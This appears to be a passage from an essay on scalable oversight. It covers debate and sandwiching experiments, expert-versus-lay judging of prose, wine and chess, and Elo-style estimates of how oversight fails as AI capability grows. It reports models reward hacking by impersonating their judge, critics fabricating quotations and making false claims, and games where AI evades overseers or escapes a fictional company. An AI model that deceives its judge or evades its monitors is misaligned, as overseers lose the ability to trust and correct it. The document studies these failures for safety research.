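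The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, which they gave only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A model could likewise get better at choosing the stronger of two paragraphs without getting better at convincing a reader.

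Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can stop a model from exploiting its judge, a behavior known as reward hacking. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary setup, the judge saw one solution and decided whether the answer was right. In debate, a critic first wrote an objection. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

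Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. In practice, keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

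The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time because its long critiques swayed the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic, although it could have checked the solution. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped a good deal with the weaker judge but had made no difference with the stronger one.

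They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, which is how most tests of taste work. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster than it did the judge that saw a single solution, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In Motwani's work on fiction, comparisons gave better results than scores. The effect may therefore depend on the task or the judge, but it's a reason not to assume that comparisons are safe.

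The critic also improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, although it learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for matching the answer key.

### Evidence that a judge can check

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives lay readers a debate or a critique to help them judge prose and then compares their verdicts with experts'. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had lay and expert judges compare the same passages but gave neither group an adviser. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models debate to write more varied text, not to help anyone judge it. The closest test for wine may be Weil's, in which a critic's descriptions did not help tasters match the wines.

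Debate will probably work less well on questions of taste than it did on the hidden stories. Suppose an editor has cut the last sentence of a scene, "She knew then that nothing would ever be the same", and a reader has to choose between the two versions. The honest advocate quotes the sentence and calls it a cliché that repeats what the scene has already shown. The other quotes the same sentence and says it gives the scene the weight it needs. The reader can check both quotations in a second and still not know which advocate is right.

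With the hidden stories, an advocate could contradict a claim by quoting the text. If one advocate said that the captain survived, the other could quote the description of the funeral. But quoting either version of the scene can't settle whether the ending needs weight, because the advocates disagree about how a feature of the text affects its quality.

The reader also loses some indirect clues when the argument is about taste. In the story debates, a claim gained credibility if the opponent couldn't refute it. A skilled opponent can dispute any claim about taste, so the reader learns little from either silence or disagreement. The non-programmers caught one liar because it talked about abstraction and metaphor when they asked for evidence, but an honest critic of a poem talks that way too.

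Readers who can't settle the dispute will probably fall back on their own taste or on whoever argues better. If they already prefer the version that experts reject, the dishonest advocate only has to tell them they are right. The debate could then make their judgments less accurate. Judging the arguments by their quality may not help much either. In one study listed by Spangher and colleagues, seven experts rated the quality of arguments, and their chance-corrected agreement was no higher than 0.22.

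Training could make this worse. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues argue that debate may reward the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more accurate. For example, a model guessing the next word of a document may correctly identify the most likely word but be unable to explain the many small patterns behind its guess, so it does better in a debate by choosing a word it can defend. They expect this wherever recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning, as it probably does in a good editor's judgement of prose. An honest advocate relying on the written criteria that missed part of what readers like in a story would lack arguments for the qualities those criteria missed.

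Debate could still help with the parts of a judgment that someone can check. An advocate can point out that a character's eyes change colour between two pages, or that three paragraphs in a row end on the same image, and the reader can then see the problem directly. Similarly, a listener can hear a problem when a bar of music is replayed, and a drinker can taste a known fault in a glass of wine.

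Long works may suit debate better than short passages. A reader with an hour to judge a novel is in much the same position as the judges of the hidden stories, because the advocates know where the relevant pages are and the reader doesn't. Elasky and colleagues mention inconsistency between sections as a flaw that debate might expose, though they haven't tested this. Debate would help the reader establish what happens in the novel and whether the plot holds together, but it wouldn't make it any easier to settle whether the ending is moving.

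For a rough estimate of the gain from debate, suppose a checkable point settles 30% of the pairs in a test, and that debate makes readers 90% accurate on those pairs while leaving them at 55% on the rest. Their overall accuracy would rise from 55% to 65.5%. Scored against a single expert who is right 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier examples, their measured accuracy would rise from 52.6% to 57.9%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,350 judgments with the debate and as many without it, whereas Carro's main debate condition had only 92.

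Rebuttals added so little for Elasky's judges that the experimenter could save work by starting with one critique per pair. Some critics could be allowed to quote the passages, and others only to describe them in general terms. If readers agree with the experts more often when the critic can quote, seeing the evidence helps them. If general descriptions work just as well, readers are probably taking the critic's word, and a dishonest critic could mislead them as easily.

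## From work experts can judge to work they cannot

If a model's critiques helped untrained readers agree with professional editors more often, a publisher could use that result as it stands. AI safety researchers would want more from it. They hope that similar help would let experts oversee a system whose work no expert can judge. That step rests on three assumptions:

1. The aid brings lay judges close to the experts' verdict.
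2. The gap between a layperson and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a superhuman system.
3. The superhuman system's errors and motives resemble those of the model in the test.

If all three hold, the aid should also help experts oversee the superhuman system.

Cotra made a more cautious version of this argument in 2021. If the same tools had worked in several fields, for people at several levels of skill, and contained no expert knowledge, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Her version extends a trend by one small step, but for music and prose there doesn't yet seem to be even a first experiment. Industry practice can't supply the missing evidence either, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading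 AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Looking good to laypeople, and to experts

A commenter on Cotra's post argued that any project that measures success by human approval will select for outputs that look good without being good. Such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the investors and engineers judging those demonstrations are also human.

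Sandwiching answers part of this objection, because experts who stay out of the work until the end can catch an output that only looks good to laypeople. The commenter accepted that, but thought it 80% likely that nobody could make sandwiching work across fields without major conceptual progress. As evidence, the commenter cited business contracts, where the owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, and an owner with legal training still tends to get a better contract. Cotra replied that few people had worked on sandwiching so far, so nobody knew whether making it work was easy or very hard. The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because a debate between models is roughly like questioning two opposing lawyers all night, which few business owners can afford.

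In fields of taste, the same objection applies to the experts. Their verdict is also a form of approval, so it safeguards the test only if experts aren't fooled by whatever fools laypeople. The fiction experts who came to prefer AI passages once the AI was fine-tuned may have recognised better writing or responded to familiar signs of it, and the study couldn't fully separate the two.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's post. He worried that people trying to make a model good at one task would spend most of their time on the details of that task, and he preferred to work directly on getting models to answer honestly to the best of their ability. Cotra replied that this would draw researchers towards errors people can already notice and away from the interesting cases, where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger found this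 fairly persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted product engineering. A guide to cork taint, for example, might make people much better at judging wine without helping them oversee an editor, so experimenters could guard against such waste by testing each aid, unchanged, in another field.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Most laypeople could close much of the gap between themselves and an expert with years of study, because the concepts exist and somebody can teach them. Another commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people will eventually have to supervise work that they lack the concepts to understand, or couldn't understand even after years of study. An aid that puts expert vocabulary into plain words might then have no vocabulary to translate. The gap between experts and the AI system may also be larger than the gap between laypeople and experts.

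Engels and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much the size matters. They rate the overseer on catching a misbehaving system, and the system on escaping notice, using the formula for chess ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of the time, one who is 100 points behind wins 36%, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

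These ratings measure skill at a particular game, and they can rise faster or more slowly than general ability. Suppose an overseer and a system would be evenly matched if they were equally able, but the system's general ability is 400 points higher. The overseer wins 9% of the time if each of those points adds a full point to the system's skill at escaping notice, and 24% of the time if each adds only half a point.

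A chain of overseers can do better or worse than a single one. In the evenly matched game, putting a trusted model halfway in ability between the overseer and the stronger model would require two successes at 24% each, so the chain would succeed 6% of the time instead of 9%. If the game instead favours overseers by 400 points at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 58% (76% at each step). Chains are therefore most useful where oversight already has an advantage.

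The team fitted such ratings to language models in four games, then predicted the success of the best chain against a system 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success | Who gained more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | System |
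| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

Success generally falls as the gap grows. Debate looks best at 51.7%, but that is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and the predicted rate approaches 50% for larger gaps. More encouragingly, stronger debaters in the main debate task were no better at winning over judges, and stronger judges chose the true side more often.

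The percentages are rough because they come from curves fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, which were told to deceive, and because general ability was measured by users' votes on chatbot answers. The comparison between games is more useful, because it shows that the same gap in ability can do very different amounts of harm. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found something similar when one model checked another's answers. A more capable checker did better on trivia questions but not on exam questions or mathematical word problems. With three tasks and few pairs of models, the trivia result could be chance.

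An experiment with one group of lay judges therefore measures how much an aid helps at only one gap in ability between judge and adviser. Experimenters could learn more by giving the same aid to beginners, keen amateurs, students and junior professionals, with the same advisers and the same senior experts as the reference. If the benefit shrank steadily as the gap widened, they would have some basis for predicting how much the aid would help experts judge advisers more capable than themselves.

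### Errors nobody would think to look for

Yudkowsky also commented on Cotra's draft, and was more positive than she had expected. He thought sandwiching might show how to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easily fooled, while other people could still check its answers. But he warned that several conditions might hold in the experiment and not later. The model might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, researchers might have applied little pressure to optimise its answers, and the test questions might resemble those used in development. He wanted researchers to list such conditions alongside a successful result. For a test with editors, the list might include the facts that the adviser had never trained on readers' verdicts, didn't know that a hidden panel would check them, and discussed only 200-word passages.

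*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a system's mistakes may become harder to find even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. The system may also make mistakes that no person would. The paper's example is a research agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could infer what is being measured. A reviewer who has only checked human work might not look at the file name.

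Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but that they are also better critics.

Some errors of superhuman systems are easy to spot. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of answers that couldn't both be right. For example, rotating the board in a chess position without pawns or castling doesn't change either side's chances. When they tested Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 such positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.6% of them. In one real game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. A beginner can see that something is wrong without knowing the best move. Searching eight times as much cut failures only by a factor of three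 to seven.

The same method could test an adviser in a field of taste. Experimenters could swap the order of two paragraphs the adviser is comparing, or change a character's surname, and any change of verdict would show that the adviser is unreliable. But an adviser that always prefers the longer paragraph would pass both checks, so training a model to pass them might only make its mistakes consistent.

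Cotra answered worries about later systems by arguing that if many researchers practice getting good work out of models that know more than they do, they are more likely to meet serious problems while the models are still too weak to do great harm. She expected large-scale treachery to follow smaller versions that people could study. The debate training described earlier supports her to some extent, since the researchers caught one model impersonating its judge and another inventing quotations. However, they had an answer key, which let them measure the damage. Her argument is weaker for a model that behaves well until it can hide its intentions. Hubinger thought it would be too late by then to rely on tools for reading a model's thoughts, and wanted researchers to use them during training to avoid creating such a model.

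### When the parts are as hard as the whole

Many oversight proposals break a hard question into easier ones, have a person judge each part, and combine the answers into a verdict on the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that this helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than they would judge the original question.

Suppose readers can tell which of two edited scenes is better 70% of the time. An adviser splits the question into five parts, and the final verdict is right only if all five answers are right. If readers answer each part correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the verdict will be right 59% of the time, which is worse than judging the scenes whole. With independent errors, splitting the question helps only if readers answer each part correctly more than 93% of the time.

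Some parts of a question may be no easier to judge than the whole. Readers can check whether a sentence repeats an earlier one, and perhaps whether an image is a cliché, but they still have to decide whether the repetition is worth keeping for its rhythm. The editors may have been arguing about that from the start. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they decide how much one experiment shows about scheming, and a mistake there could invalidate a whole safety assessment. The paper leaves open how often the parts of an alignment question are easier than the whole.

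Combining the answers is also difficult, because they may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is scheming, and each would always clear an honest model but would clear a scheming one half of the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the evidence favours honesty by about 1,000 to 1. If there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them clear any model, the evidence favours honesty by only about 10 to 1. Comparing the studies would not reveal the false assumption, because all ten would share it.

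The paper treats writing as a task that people can supervise reliably. That may be true of a clear email, but evidence from fiction and editing makes it doubtful for literary prose. The paper also recommends the sandwich design for testing oversight, and suggests using research problems solved after the model's training data ended, which have known answers and so don't need a panel.

### What superhuman taste could mean

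Chess engines are plainly superhuman because they beat every human player. If editors' agreement is what makes one version of a text better than another, it is less clear what it would mean for an AI to judge prose better than every editor.

Outscoring people on a human-written answer key doesn't prove that a system is better at the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined language-understanding tests on which computers had outscored people. In one set of ten tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the people had often answered only a fraction of the questions, as few as 3% in one task, and those who set the human score for another earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some reference answers were also wrong or open to honest disagreement. A system can match such answers by picking up patterns in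 how people wrote the key, even when a person who answers on the merits would lose the point.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, offer a stricter test. They assume that each item has a correct answer that nobody can see. If experts tend to be right about the same items, their average accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of the rate at which two of them agree. The chess masters who agreed on 63% of explanations would then be right at most about 79% of the time. Under a second assumption, a model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel's combined verdict. So a model that matched the panel on 85% of items would be more accurate than the average expert, although their method would need about 1,500 items to establish this with 95% confidence.

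The second assumption is that when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the panel's mistake. This is a strong assumption for a model that has learned from experts. Suppose each expert is right only 40% of the time on a misleading set of paired passages. Two experts agree 52% of the time, so the limit on their accuracy is 72%. A model that always gives the answer most experts would give will be wrong on nearly every pair, but it will match a large panel almost every time and easily pass the test.

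A model can still beat individual experts by being more consistent. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Goldberg in which a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts. The model probably applied their usual rule without their lapses. An AI editor could be superhuman in this sense if it predicted the profession's settled opinion better than any one editor does.

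The model could also be ahead of the profession. Experimenters might record which passages a panel of experts prefers, keep the model's choices secret, and ask the panel again after a year. If the experts moved towards the model's choices more often than away from them, the model would have detected something that they took longer to see. Secrecy is essential because a model that argues for its choices may change the experts' taste instead of predicting it.

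If expert agreement is all that makes a passage good, a model cannot be right about a passage when the whole profession would always disagree with it. Some theoretical protocols accept this limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a design that treats human judgments as defining what is correct and needs only a few of them to catch a false claim. The paper's own guarantees instead allow for a person who carries out a check wrongly, which makes sense only if the check has a correct answer that doesn't depend on that person's judgment.

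People discussing Cotra's post ran into the same difficulty with moral questions. One objected that laypeople and experts can disagree about abortion without either being mistaken, so it makes little sense to score one group against the other. Another replied that avoiding disaster depends mainly on values so obvious that nobody debates them, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron. Whether an AI system is scheming is also a question of fact, even if no expert can answer it, so a panel of safety researchers could all agree and still be wrong. A panel of wine critics perhaps could not be wrong in that way about which wine is better.

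### Trying the last step in chess

Chess has facts that people miss and a way to uncover them, so researchers can use it to test whether results from work experts can judge carry over to work they cannot. They could develop an aid with club players who take advice from masters, one of whom is lying. Once the aid worked, they would give it, unchanged, to grandmasters taking advice from engines stronger than any human. They would score the grandmasters' choices using the strongest engine available, with much more time to search. The researchers could predict the grandmasters' improvement from the club players' results and check whether the prediction held.

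Existing work covers only parts of this. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions learned from a superhuman player, but the solutions weren't designed to mislead them, and AlphaZero's own moves counted as the correct answers.

A verdict from outside the profession matters most when the system does something new. Press and Golubev give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's team estimated that a human would have played that move only once in 10,000 times. A test that scored moves by agreement with human players would have marked it wrong.

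The engine can judge moves but not explanations, and the masters often disagreed about the explanations. Press and Golubev's automatic score can partly assess them. On questions where at least three-quarters of the masters agreed, the masters preferred the higher-scoring explanation 64% of the time when the scores differed by at least 0.25, and 77% when the scores differed by at least 0.75.

Researchers would probably learn more from a negative result in this experiment than from a positive one. In chess, a judge can play out a refutation on the board. If an aid that helped club players did nothing for grandmasters even there, researchers would have little reason to expect better where advisers can only argue. A positive result would show only that the inference can work where claims are unusually easy to check. The dishonest engines would also be lying on instruction, so the experiment couldn't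 show how a system with its own aims would behave.

### Lessons that could travel

The experiments' findings about lay judges are likely to hold for experts too, because an expert who oversees a superhuman system is in the same position as a lay judge. Experts may also summarise a critic's objections instead of checking them, or credit a claim because nobody has disputed it. They may have weaknesses of their own, like the New Zealand wine experts who were misled by a wine's colour.

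The arithmetic of panels and confidence is the same in any field, but it assumes conditions that may not be met. For example, ten copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent errors.

Methods for building a reference verdict also transfer. Random order, hidden repeats and separate panels work as well for research proposals as for wine. Planted flaws may be the most valuable, because nobody has to be able to judge the original. An experimenter can secretly break one step in a superhuman system's long safety argument and measure whether experts find the flaw more often with an aid. The AI Security Institute's researchers suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team look for them with AI help. People may still miss a system's own errors if those look nothing like the planted ones.

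Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' study, the gain came mostly from judges accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Those figures come from particular models working on code and logic puzzles, and the researchers leave open whether the effect extends to work such as creative writing. The results also raise two questions that apply in any field: whether the critic is a better judge than the person it advises, and whether that person checks its claims.

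A success rate measured on one kind of work doesn't carry over to another in this way. In the experiments described earlier, human judges' accuracy after debates between models ranged from 58% to 88%, so a developer who needs a figure for a new kind of work has to measure it there. If no expert can judge the work, planting flaws in it can provide part of the answer, and the rest may come only from seeing what happens when people act on the system's advice.
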